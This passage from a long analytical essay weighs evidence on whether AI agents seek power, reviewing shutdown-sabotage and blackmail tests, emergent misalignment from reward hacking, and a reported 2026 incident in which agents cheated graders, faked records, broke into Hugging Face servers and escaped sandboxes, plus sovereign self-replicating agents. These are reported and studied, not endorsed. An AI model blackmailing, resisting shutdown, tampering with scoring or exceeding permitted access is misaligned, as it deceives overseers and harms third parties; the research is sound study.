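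$$\frac{1}{1 + 1000 \times 2^{-k}}$$

which is 3% if *k* is 5, 51% if *k* is 10 and 99.9% if *k* is 20. Everything depends on *k*, which nobody knows how to measure for a real system. The intended goal might not even be the simplest. "Run right" is simpler than "find the coin", and that was what the CoinRun agent learned.

A schemer would also be harder to detect than a network that has memorised its training examples. The memorising network fails on new examples, so developers can catch it with an ordinary test. A capable schemer would do well on those examples too, and would behave differently only when it could gain by doing so.

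Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming arising by itself is perhaps 0.1% or less. They briefly give some positive reasons for such a low figure, for example that networks tend to learn functions that change little when their inputs change a little, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply on a subtle cue. But most of their essay shows that an argument for a high probability is unsound, which doesn't establish that the probability is low.

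### Consistent wrongdoing or a mess

Even a system with a bad goal is much less dangerous if it can't stick to it. Hägele and colleagues tested whether AI models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing different things each time. They ran each task at least 30 times on models including Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included difficult science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. They split the errors into two parts:

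$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Suppose a timber agent should order 100 beams. If it orders 120 every time, the bias is 20, the variance is zero, and the squared error is 400. If it orders 80 half the time and 120 the other half, the average squared error is still 400, but all of it comes from variance. An agent with a hidden interest in ordering too many beams would look like the first case. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

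Hägele and colleagues found that incoherence rose the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions, but their errors on the hardest ones tended to be less consistent, although this trend was noisy. In a toy experiment, they trained networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Making the networks larger reduced bias faster than variance, which suggests that the networks learned the correct target before they learned to reach it reliably. The researchers expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the determined pursuit of a wrong goal.

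This is evidence against the picture of a machine that never wavers, but it comes from tasks with a known right answer and, in the researchers' view, no significant reward misspecification. They worry that where the training objective itself is wrong, consistent error would come to dominate as models improve. An AI that reliably raises its score by cheating is making this kind of error. Developers can also reduce variance. When the researchers averaged several answers to the same question, it fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers. Averaging is hard to do with actions that can't be undone, but a company selling agents has a strong reason to make them more reliable.

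### Repairing known faults automatically

If training produces bad tendencies, developers may still be able to train them out. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 attempt this. For each of ten faults, including deception, reward hacking and power-seeking, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods, trying each on a small language model for about 30 minutes, and sharing the results.

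An agent's score was the geometric mean of its progress on three to five tests, so it couldn't succeed by improving on one and ignoring the others. A method that closed 80% of the gap to perfect behaviour on two tests and none on a third would score zero, even though its ordinary average would be 53%. The researchers also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

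For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. Selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they mostly reduced the faults in longer conversations designed to provoke them. Twenty-eight human researchers spent up to eight hours each proposing ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method did better on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

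In another trial, closer to what companies would need, Chen and colleagues had the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 correct an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, that version scored 65% on a behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the released model.

These results count against the idea that bad tendencies are too deep for training to change. A developer who can measure power-seeking can apparently reduce it quickly and with few resources, at least in the form the tests measure. The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly by resubmitting the same model to try to get a higher score by chance.

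Faults that nobody has measured are a harder problem. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, leaving developers wrongly confident that a system is safe. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to work that is hard to check. They also didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

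### Understanding a value without holding it

Thorstad's exchange with GPT-4o showed that a language model can explain why an act is wrong, but not that the model cares. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini themselves cite a case in which InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, explained how to steal without getting caught. Its training had rewarded helpful answers to harmless questions, and it apparently learned to give helpful answers to harmful ones too.

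In November 2025, Anthropic published a worrying experiment on how such values can go wrong. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a pretrained model extra documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, such as making a program exit early with a signal that everything had passed. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing tasks they knew were open to such cheating.

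The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At the same point in training, it began to behave worse on tests unrelated to passing programming tasks. When the researchers asked it about its goals, about half its responses included reasoning about hiding harmful aims behind a friendly answer. When they asked it to help write a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time, although it had not been rewarded for either behavior.

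Training on human judgements only partly fixed this. The model behaved well in ordinary conversations but still misbehaved in some of the more complex agent tasks, as one would expect if training had improved its conduct mainly where people were judging it. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting worked better. It still cheated nearly every time, but its wider misconduct fell by 75% to 90%.

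The cheating itself seems to have done less harm than what it implied about the model's character. Pretraining had taught the model that people who break rules to cheat tend to be untrustworthy in other ways, and rewarding forbidden cheating apparently pushed it towards that whole character. On this reading, training on tasks can also affect a model's concern for people. The experiment was somewhat artificial, since the researchers supplied the tricks and chose tasks where the tricks would work. Still, it shows that a narrow reward can lead to broad misconduct, and that a sentence of instruction can prevent most of it.

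In September 2026, OpenAI shelved its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in the company's own tests. In some tests it didn't accurately report what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking back. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* adds that the model had improved at finishing jobs rather than stopping early. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted limits while letting it push through obstacles.

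One would expect this trade-off if rewarding completed tasks also rewards ignoring obstacles, including the need for people's permission. But OpenAI still had to investigate the cause of the regression, and the press reports give no figures for how often the model misbehaved. Overstepping a task is also very different from seeking control. The episode is better evidence against the assumption that more capable models automatically become better behaved, which Thorstad's argument about misgeneralisation partly relied on. OpenAI also found the fault before release and acted on it.

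### Hinton's maternal instincts

At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton proposed that developers give AI systems "maternal instincts" rather than rely on obedience. He doubted that people could keep a much more intelligent system submissive, and the only example he could think of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one was a baby and its mother. He admitted that he didn't know how to build such an instinct.

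Hinton's proposal uses one part of the convergence argument, that a system would resist changes to its goals, to people's advantage. He expected most caring AI mothers not to want to lose their maternal instinct, like the father who refused the pill. But if the system cared about something slightly different from people's welfare, the same resistance would make that mistake harder to correct.

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, told CNN that Hinton had framed the problem wrongly, and that AI should preserve people's dignity and agency. Her objection is serious because caring about someone's welfare isn't the same as respecting their authority. A mother cares enormously about her toddler's interests, but she will still carry him out of the sea against his will. An AI that treated people this way would still dominate them, though they would probably be comfortable.

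LeCun was more sympathetic, describing the idea as a simplified version of his own proposal to build fixed objectives and limits into AI systems, including empathy and submission to humans. Both proposals still face the difficulty with training. Parental care evolved over a very long time, through selection based on whether children survived. A person rating a chatbot's answers can check whether it sounds caring, but a system can learn to satisfy the judge instead of doing the task, as the ball-grasping agent did. The property Hinton describes would be desirable, but nobody has yet shown how to produce it reliably in a very capable system.

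### An experiment that could decide between them

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argues that Yudkowsky and Soares don't present a theory about alien goals that data could refute. The optimists need a testable prediction too. One experiment would take a model that had passed the best available alignment training and give it much more reinforcement learning on long, difficult tasks. Testers not involved in the training would then offer it chances to gain by harming people or escaping human control, in situations it couldn't recognise as tests.

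Testers could vary the stakes to measure how much weight the agent gives people. If it refuses to gain £20 by costing a stranger £200, it gives each pound he loses more than a tenth of the weight it gives a pound of its own, provided it expects no punishment and isn't just following a rule. Refusing to gain £2 from the same £200 loss shows only that the weight is more than a hundredth. The testers could also repeat each situation many times, as Hägele and colleagues did, and see whether the agent's departures from its instructions had no pattern or kept leading to the same result, such as more access or less supervision.

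If the weight stayed high as the models became more capable, and their mistakes remained scattered, the fear that training produces dangerous goals would lose most of its support. If longer training steadily lowered the weight, and the mistakes increasingly tended towards control across otherwise unrelated tasks, that would be the evidence Thorstad says is missing. The experiment depends on the model not knowing that it is being tested, which becomes harder to arrange as models improve. To settle the question for those models, researchers would probably have to read a system's goals directly from its internal workings, and show that these goals correctly predict how it acts when it believes nobody can stop it.

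## Whether AI agents now reach for power

Nobody has run quite that experiment, but since 2025 researchers have tested for simpler signs of power-seeking, such as whether an AI agent interferes when somebody tries to switch it off. In the summer of 2026, agents also broke into real companies, which gave investigators better evidence than staged tests.

### Shutdown and blackmail in the tests of 2025

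Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, ran the best-known shutdown test. It gave models a series of easy maths problems and, partway through, warned them that the computer was about to shut down. The shutdown depended on a short program that the model could edit. News Ghana reports that OpenAI's o3 changed or disabled that program in 79 of 100 runs and carried on working.

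This is very close to Russell's coffee robot, since a model can't finish its maths on a computer that is off. But in those 100 runs Palisade hadn't told o3 to allow the shutdown. When Palisade added that instruction, o3 interfered in only 7 of 100 runs.

In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought even the remaining cases had a mundane explanation. Palisade had given two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, without making clear which took priority. They read the reasoning that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote during the test and concluded that it was misguidedly trying to finish its main task. When they told the models that allowing the shutdown took priority, Gemini, o3 and the smaller o4-mini all stopped interfering.

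Palisade then tried clearer instructions on more models. xAI's Grok 4 at first sabotaged the shutdown in about 93% of runs. Telling it that it must allow the shutdown, even with problems left to solve, reduced this to 72%. When Palisade moved the instruction to the system prompt, the standing instructions that are meant to carry the most authority, the figure rose to 97%. Nobody has a good explanation for this increase. Models also resisted more when Palisade told them that they would never run again.

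Ambiguity therefore seems to explain o3's behaviour but not Grok 4's. That explanation is only partly reassuring, because instrumental convergence predicts that a system will resist shutdown to finish its work, which is roughly what Rajamanoharan and Nanda found. It is more encouraging that a single sentence ended the resistance in three models they tested, since a model that cared only about the maths would have ignored it.

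In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4 played an assistant at a fictional company. It came across emails implying that an engineer was about to replace it and that he was having an affair. In about 84% of runs, it threatened to reveal the affair.

In the runs behind that figure, the emails described the replacement as a more capable model with the same values. An agent that wanted only to achieve its goals should have accepted such a successor, just as the coffee robot would accept an identical robot bringing the coffee, so the blackmail doesn't fit instrumental reasoning very well. The model may have been attached to its own survival, or continuing a story the way such stories usually go.

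Another of Anthropic's scenarios fits the theory better. When Opus 4 believed that its makers would retrain it in ways that contradicted its values, it sometimes copied itself to an outside server. In a case involving military weapons, it wrote in its log that it had saved a version of itself to preserve a system with beneficial purposes. Bostrom had predicted that agents would protect their goals this way, and many people would approve of the goals Opus 4 was protecting.

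Anthropic later extended the blackmail test to 16 models from several companies in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). In the main version, Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. In a harsher version, an executive was trapped in a server room running out of oxygen, and the model could cancel the call for help. According to News Ghana, the models cancelled it about 60% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 94% of the time.

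Critics objected that the researchers had designed the scenarios to produce blackmail. They had left the model few choices besides blackmail and acceptance, and the affair was an obvious cue. Anthropic agreed that the situations were artificial and said that it knew of no such case in real use. But the models weren't simply playing along with a test. Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in under 7% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested.

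That difference makes later improvements hard to interpret. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did far better in scenarios of this kind, but the model also tended to say that it was probably being tested.

InstrumentalEval, a benchmark published by Yufei He and colleagues in early 2025, consists of 76 short tasks that give a model an opportunity to copy itself, avoid shutdown, acquire resources without permission or deceive people. Another model judges the answers. Models trained heavily by reinforcement learning showed such behaviour in about 43% of cases, roughly twice as often as models trained mainly on human judgements. The benchmark's weakness is that the models only write about what they would do. In a 2026 study using the same tasks, Jakub Hościłowicz found that one model's rate was above 80% when a short addition to the prompt encouraged such behaviour and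 below 3% when the addition discouraged it. If a sentence can change the score that much, the score mostly measures how the model responds to cues and is weak evidence of any settled goal.

### From a missing file to a break-in

The Hugging Face incident began with a training run on 8 May, in which an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files that it couldn't reach because it had no internet access (OpenAI, *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 2026). OpenAI hadn't meant to set an impossible task. The agent spent a long time trying to get online through the internal store from which agents fetched software, but failed. Four days later, another agent that needed a protein database left a note in the same store asking any agent that had the file to upload it.

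Other agents found such notes and added their own, and by 26 May some had used what they learned to reach the internet. In late June, agents taking a cybersecurity test gained administrator control of the store, and one of them created a permanent account in it. OpenAI's staff traced some odd activity to the test on 27 June, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. The store crashed on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, closed the gaps it had found, and restarted its cybersecurity tests three days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises that the company had missed several warning signs or failed to act on them.

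Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened next. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based mainly on the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts that include their written reasoning. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and bring back some data as proof. Some of the flaws turned out to be unusable, so the agents assigned to them could not pass honestly. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat were usually from this group.

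OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a new message board and used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents wanted a passing score. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, says in a short summary of the findings that within four hours they had a cheat that could produce the required proof for any task. But they expected the automated scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained the proof in the wrong way. To avoid this, hundreds of agents spent the next few days trying to swap the software they were supposed to attack for an easier version, alter their own records or tamper with the grading. OpenAI hadn't set up a transcript check, so the original cheat would have worked.

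The agents were interested in Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for much of the AI industry, because it might hold records of other attempts at the test. METR thinks they mainly wanted to understand how the scoring worked and cared less about finding correct answers, since many were already sure their own task was impossible. OpenAI puts more weight on their hope of finding solutions.

OpenAI's technical report says that the agents found login details for 14 Hugging Face users, ran their own commands on 41 of the company's servers, got administrator-level control of one group of machines and downloaded four private collections of code. Activity fell sharply on 12 July. By then, many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of all the main coordinators that METR identified, and the agents had found nothing useful in their search for information about the scorer.

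### What the agents did for one another

Some of the power agents gained in July was over other agents. One agent, which METR calls PHASEONE[big], sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Of the 30 agents METR picked at random, 9 had done work that traced back to PHASEONE[big]. It had no authority over any of them, but gained influence through persuasion and by being useful.

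Some agents were also willing to fail their own task to help the others. Several volunteered to crash the software they were supposed to break into, to see what would replace it, even though doing so would almost certainly end their own chance of passing. War on the Rocks' *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI* quotes one agent that wrote "Sacrifice rational" after concluding that its own utility might already be near zero.

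That agent's reasoning needs one more premise. Suppose an agent has a chance *q* of passing, and that by giving it up it could raise the chances of *n* other agents by *d* each. If it gives their scores a weight of *w* compared with its own, it gains by volunteering when

$$w\,n\,d > q$$

Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of success, and volunteering would raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. It gains by volunteering if *w*, the weight it gives to the others' success, is above about 0.007. If *w* is zero, it never gains by volunteering, even when it has no chance left. So these agents were not simply maximising their own scores. From their reasoning, METR found that they were generally inclined to help their "peers" and believed that research into cheating would be widely useful.

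They did not show Hugging Face the same consideration. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in, although they recognised that it was unethical and outside their assigned task. A few refused. War on the Rocks cites one that called the work "clearly infrastructure hacking".

The agents also tried to hide things. METR found clear signs of faked records in at least 96 transcripts, all from small tests. In every case the investigators saw, the agent's stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, and it did not mention deceiving people. METR knows this because the agents did little to disguise their written reasoning.

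The evidence has gaps. There was so much text that METR relied heavily on AI systems to read it, and those systems made mistakes. The investigators couldn't question the internal research model that did most of the damage. OpenAI agreed the list of questions with them, but it chose the period under review, which ended on 13 July, and it could remove confidential material. OpenAI says that agents went on to compromise more of its own systems after that date. Outsiders have examined these later events least, although they are the most serious for anyone worried about control.

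### How often agents behave like this

The Hugging Face agents ran without the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its products, in a test that rewarded breaking into things, so it is risky to generalise from them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* lists many things that AI systems can do, including getting round shutdown mechanisms to continue a task, but the list doesn't show how often they do them.

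The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reports some rough figures on cheating by leading AI models (CNAS, 2026). It cites METR's finding that at least one in six of the models' successes on METR's hardest tasks involved cheating, and tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which every leading model cheated or tried to. Cheating isn't the same as gaining power, though the incident at OpenAI grew out of it.

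In August, AISI described something closer to the Hugging Face case. Anadolu, the Turkish news agency, reports that in the most serious episode Anthropic's Mythos used fake accounts imitating real people to get access to a service for use in attempted cyberattacks, then tried to hide its tracks. AISI said that it had not previously seen autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. Anthropic had by then found three cases in which its models escaped from tests, and Meta disclosed a break-in by one of its models the following day. The models had again been working on cybersecurity tasks, so it is unsurprising that they attacked computers, but they chose the targets themselves.

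In a much smaller case, the clearest from ordinary life, an Australian man reportedly asked an agent to get him into a popular Pilates class. It hacked the gym's booking system, booked further ahead than the rules allowed, and cancelled another customer's place to move him up the waiting list. The agent seems to have meant the other customer no harm, but it apparently gave her place no weight.

Common Dreams reports on a British study that found agents lying to users and disobeying commands nearly five times as often as in the previous October. The researchers gathered the cases from posts on X. More people were using agents by then, and they were more likely to post about misbehaviour once it was in the news, so the increase may be due more to these changes than to agents behaving worse.

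### Christiano and Thickstun on the same facts

Christiano and Wiblin think the Hugging Face incident had most of the elements of a takeover attempt, except the ambition to take over. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, however, told Anadolu that the incidents show an alignment problem, in which an AI successfully pursues the objective somebody gave it, but in a way that person did not intend. He warned against treating each incident as evidence of "rogue AI", and said that the scenario in which a machine rapidly becomes too clever for people to control has not happened.

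Thickstun also suspects the companies of salesmanship. He said OpenAI has always had an interest in exaggerating what its systems can do, and might gain from regulation that put the biggest firms at the centre of oversight. These motives are a good reason to read the companies' descriptions with care, but they don't explain the break-in itself, because Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, said the claim of a marketing gimmick had become harder to defend once similar behaviour turned up in other evaluations, including AISI's.

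Several facts about the agents' motives favour Thickstun. The agents went to Hugging Face for information about a test and lost interest when they didn't find any. They hid their work from a scorer, not from their makers. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do, with some caution.

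But other facts don't fit his description. An agent that wrecks its own run to help others is no longer pursuing the objective it was given, even by unintended means. OpenAI described the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. Schneier compares agents to a genie that grants a wish in the wrong way, and says they can "misconstrue context". That may be true of the Pilates booking, but the July agents did not misunderstand what people wanted. They wrote down that the attack was out of bounds and then joined it.

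Christiano's reading explains the escalation better. An agent that wants a high score has a reason to seek access, then information, then allies, then control of the grading, and the agents roughly followed this sequence. Each of these helped with a very wide range of tasks, which is why agents with hundreds of different targets could cooperate to get them. This is the best evidence so far for what Thorstad calls Goal Pursuit, the claim that capable agents will tend to pursue power.

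The July incident gives much less support to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. A student who breaks into the examinations office to change her marks exposes weak security and takes many of the same steps as someone trying to seize the university, but she stops once her marks are changed. Christiano worries that an agent wouldn't stop there, because it would have to protect its control of the grading. The July agents never got that far, at least in the period METR examined, so we can't tell from the incident whether they would have.

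Nate Soares drew attention to the agents' initiative. He told DT Next that they had committed crimes for which a human would be severely punished, and called the incident "GPT's first felony". The comparison is useful because courts distinguish a crime from its motive, and a person can be guilty of a serious crime committed for a petty reason.

### Agents that keep themselves running

In a report published in the autumn of 2026, CNAS argues that the summer's incidents drew attention to the wrong danger. Euronews' *Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign agents' could evade every kill switch* (2026) sums up the report as a warning about agents that never stop. According to Digi24's *Agenții AI care scapă de sub control ar putea să nu fie cel mai mare pericol*, the policy researcher Ben Hayum calls the agents that escaped during the summer "persistent". He reserves "sovereign" for agents that pursue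 their own survival outside human control by obtaining computing power, copying themselves across networks and resisting shutdown.

Hayum describes three ways an agent could become sovereign. Someone might tell it to survive, someone might give it a task so long or hard that it never finishes, or it might work out for itself that staying in existence is the best way to do its job. Only the third depends on the agent discovering Omohundro's reasoning unaided. The first only requires a person to give the instruction, and people have already had that idea. Hayum's example is Conway, a platform that appeared in February 2026, whose developers claimed to have built an AI that could cover its own costs, reproduce and evolve without human help. He adds that agents had limited abilities at the time and have improved considerably since.

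Computer scientists were studying the same possibility. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, 2026) examined the remaining technical barriers to such systems and the problems these systems would cause for security and government. The barriers were still substantial in the spring of 2025. News Ghana describes tests in which agents could rent computers, write self-spreading programs and copy a model out of a weakly protected system, but could not reliably set up copies that would last.

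An AI agent can support itself and spread only if it earns more than it costs to run. Suppose each copy costs $50 a day to run and earns $60, and starting another copy costs $100. Each copy can then pay for a new one every ten days, so one agent becomes about a thousand in 100 days. If each copy earns $49 instead, it loses money and eventually runs out. The thousand copies would also compete with one another for work, which would push their earnings down unless they stole money instead. So a small improvement in what such agents can earn could be enough for them to go from being unable to spread to spreading fast, but they wouldn't keep growing at that rate forever.

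This helps explain some of Hayum's eight recommendations. According to Novosti's *Najveći rizik AI su agenti koji teže sopstvenom opstanku bez nadzora*, he wants stronger identity checks, cybersecurity and payment systems, all of which would make it more expensive for an agent to support itself. He also wants international limits on releasing models that anyone can download, legal liability for people who build or launch sovereign agents, and testing for such agents by developers and government agencies in secure environments. Since prevention might fail, he thinks the United States should prepare to limit what sovereign agents could do.

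The newsletter Hyperdimensional doubts that alignment would solve the problem, though it accepts that good training might make a company's agents less likely to seek such independence, or more likely to use it in ways that benefit people.

Hayum has identified a gap in the evidence, because we can learn little about an agent whose task never ends from one that stops when its test ends. But in his worst case, a varied population of agents becomes a permanent part of society. The agents would have to stay solvent, hidden and uncorrected for years while people looked for them, and nobody has yet seen that combination.

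### How to tell a grab from a lasting bid

An agent that takes whatever its task requires and one that wants lasting power can look identical during the task, but they should behave differently when circumstances change.

| Change in the situation | An agent bound to its task | An agent that seeks lasting power |
|---|---|---|
| The task ends | Stops using the access it gained | Keeps the access, or hides it |
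| An equally good agent offers to take over | Has no reason to object | Tries to stay in place |
| Access costs something now and will help only with later tasks | Doesn't pay | Pays, if the later benefit is large enough |
| Somebody orders it to stop | May resist until the task is done | May obey for now, if that protects its position |

A test could provide numbers for the third row. Suppose keeping an administrator's password lowers an agent's score on its present task by 2 points but has a one-in-ten chance of adding 50 points on a future one. The password is then worth 5 points on average to an agent that weighs future tasks as heavily as the present one, so that agent should keep it, while an agent that counts only its present task should give it up. Testers could increase the penalty until the agent gives up the password, and so estimate how much weight it gives to future tasks.

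Ordinary safety checks could at least partly cover the last row. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation orders its agents to stop, then checks that they have stopped and can no longer access any systems. The proposal covers teams of agents as well as single ones, since the July agents were dangerous mostly in a group. A drill would catch the kind of resistance that Palisade found, but an agent that obeyed for strategic reasons would pass, so the other rows still matter.

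The investigation of the Hugging Face incident didn't cover most of these questions. METR's agreement with OpenAI left out whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, whether they were part of a wider pattern, and how training had produced the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to trace such behaviour to the training runs that may have rewarded it, and thinks this could take weeks or months.

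OpenAI says that the research model's agents had trained during the weeks when the first message board and the unintended internet access were available. When OpenAI closed those routes, agents running on that model found new ones within days, for a completely different kind of task. Training records might explain why. If training had rewarded them for finding files that way, they may have learned to look for access and allies whenever they got stuck, much as the CoinRun agent learned to run right. Agents would carry such a habit from one task to the next, though it would fall short of an ambition to rule anyone.

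## Whether ruthless dealing wins

During the July break-in, the agent with the most influence over the others gained it by persuading them and making itself useful. This fits badly with the popular worry that a bargainer with no empathy and a strong drive to win will gain more power than anyone else. Many people have these traits, so psychologists can check how much power they gain.

### Ruthless people at work

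Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020), in *People with disagreeable personalities (selfish, combative, and manipulative)*, compared the personalities of American students with the power they held at work about 14 years later. They defined disagreeable people as quarrelsome, cold, callous and selfish. In the first study, 457 participants reported their own influence, rank and control over subordinates. In the second, which had 214 participants, 540 of their coworkers also rated them.

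Being disagreeable made almost no difference to how much power students later had. A student one standard deviation more disagreeable than average had 0.045 standard deviations more power in the first study and 0.020 more in the second, and neither figure is statistically distinguishable from zero. The larger figure would move someone from the 50th percentile of power to about the 52nd. Extraversion, which means being sociable, energetic and assertive, had an effect of about 0.25, enough to move them to the 60th. Disagreeable people did no better even in combative workplaces.

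The second study suggests why. Disagreeable people were more intimidating, which was linked to having more power, but they were also less generous and helpful, which was linked to having less. The two effects (about +0.11 and −0.16) roughly cancelled out.

The participants had all attended American universities, and the study measured how people gain power, not how they keep it. Anderson also told Medical Xpress (2020) that the findings don't directly apply to electoral politics, though he thought disagreeable politicians might struggle to keep their allies. Nasty people reached the top about as often as nice ones, so the results don't show that organisations keep nasty people out.

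Research on psychopathic tendencies has found something similar. Landay, Harms and Credé (2019), in *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?*, combined 92 samples and found that people with such tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders and slightly less effective once they did. These tendencies had a moderate negative correlation with inspiring leadership. The small advantage in becoming a leader appeared in men but largely not in women. Credé told Iowa State University (2018) that there was "simply no evidence" that psychopaths fill every executive suite. PsyPost reports on a later analysis of 166 samples, with nearly 50,000 people, in which more psychopathic people tended to do their jobs worse.

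Psychopathic tendencies, as these researchers measure them, combine boldness, impulsiveness and meanness, and only meanness is a lack of empathy. The other two probably account for some of the results. In a summary for SPSP, a society of personality psychologists, Landay and Harms suggest that a moderate level of these tendencies may suit a leader best, because boldness helps with hard decisions. *Narcissism and Leadership*, another meta-analysis, found that narcissists become leaders more often and that their extraversion explains this difference.

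A lack of empathy doesn't seem to bring people much power, but this may not hold for an AI, which could be indifferent to people without being impulsive. The disagreeable people in Anderson's study were at a disadvantage because they behaved less generously, whereas an indifferent AI could behave generously whenever that served its goals. It might be able to keep this up for 14 years, which is hard for a callous person.

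### When betrayal costs more than it brings

Whether generosity is the better strategy depends on whether the two sides will meet again. In the prisoner's dilemma from the earlier discussion of trade, both sides score 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they betray each other. If only one betrays, it scores 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, betrayal scores more whatever the other side does.

Now suppose they play round after round, and that one partner never forgives. She cooperates until the other betrays her once, then betrays him for ever. Let *δ* be how much the next round counts compared with the present one. It can be below 1 because the other player is impatient or because the dealings might end. If he always cooperates, his total is 3 + 3*δ* + 3*δ*² and so on, which comes to 3/(1 − *δ*). If he betrays her now, he gets 5 once and 1 in every later round. Cooperating is at least as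 good when

$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; 5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}$$

which simplifies to *δ* ≥ 1/2. If the next round counts 90% as much as this one, cooperation is worth 30 and betrayal 14. If it counts only 30% as much, cooperation is worth about 4.3 and betrayal 5.4.

This calculation doesn't depend on empathy. A player who doesn't care about his partner will still deal honestly with her for years if he expects enough future business, but he will stop when he no longer expects it.

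One such change is that both players know which round is the last. Neither can be punished after that round, so both betray in it. Because both expect this, cooperating in the round before gains them nothing either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Real people often cooperate until near the end anyway, but a player that strictly calculated its own gain would not.

Another is that the partner's punishment stops hurting. Suppose the betrayer can get *P* a round without her cooperation, instead of 1. The condition becomes

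$$\delta \;\ge\; \frac{2}{5-P}$$

With *P* at 2.5, honesty is worthwhile only if the next round counts at least 80% as much as this one. With *P* at 3, he does as well without her as with her, and no amount of patience makes honesty worthwhile. An AI that came to run its own data centres and factories would be moving towards that point. Honesty also isn't worthwhile if she can't retaliate at all, since he can then collect 5 in every round. Repeated dealing therefore protects people as long as the AI needs something they can withhold.

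### Programs that won without beating anyone

In 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to send him programs for a tournament of this game. Each program played the others for 200 rounds. The winner was Tit for Tat, one of the simplest entries, which cooperates first and then copies whatever the other player did last. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament, which drew 62 entries. The entrants knew what had won before, and Tit for Tat won again.

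Tit for Tat can never finish a match with more points than its opponent, because it never betrays first. It won because it did well with nearly everybody, while programs that tried to take advantage of others ended up in long runs of mutual betrayal. The eight highest scorers in the first tournament were all programs that never betrayed first. Trying to win each encounter is therefore a poor way to get the most overall, and a machine that tried to beat everyone it met might end up with less than one that tried only to increase its own total.

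The results depended on who took part. In 2004, a team from the University of Southampton entered 60 programs in an anniversary tournament. The programs recognised one another by their opening moves, and then one let the other betray it in every round. The team took the top three places, while many of the self-sacrificing programs finished near the bottom. An AI company that runs thousands of copies of one model could do much the same.

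The physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson found a subtler form of ruthlessness in 2012. Their player decides what to do from the previous round alone. In one version it cooperates with probability 11/13 if both cooperated, 1/2 if it was the only one to cooperate, and 7/26 if it was the only one to betray. It never cooperates if both betrayed. Over a long match this forces the scores per round into the relation

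$$s_{\text{extortioner}} - 1 \;=\; 3\,(s_{\text{partner}} - 1)$$

whatever the partner does. The partner does best by always cooperating, which earns him 1.91 a round and the extortioner 3.73. If he cares only about his own score, he gives in.

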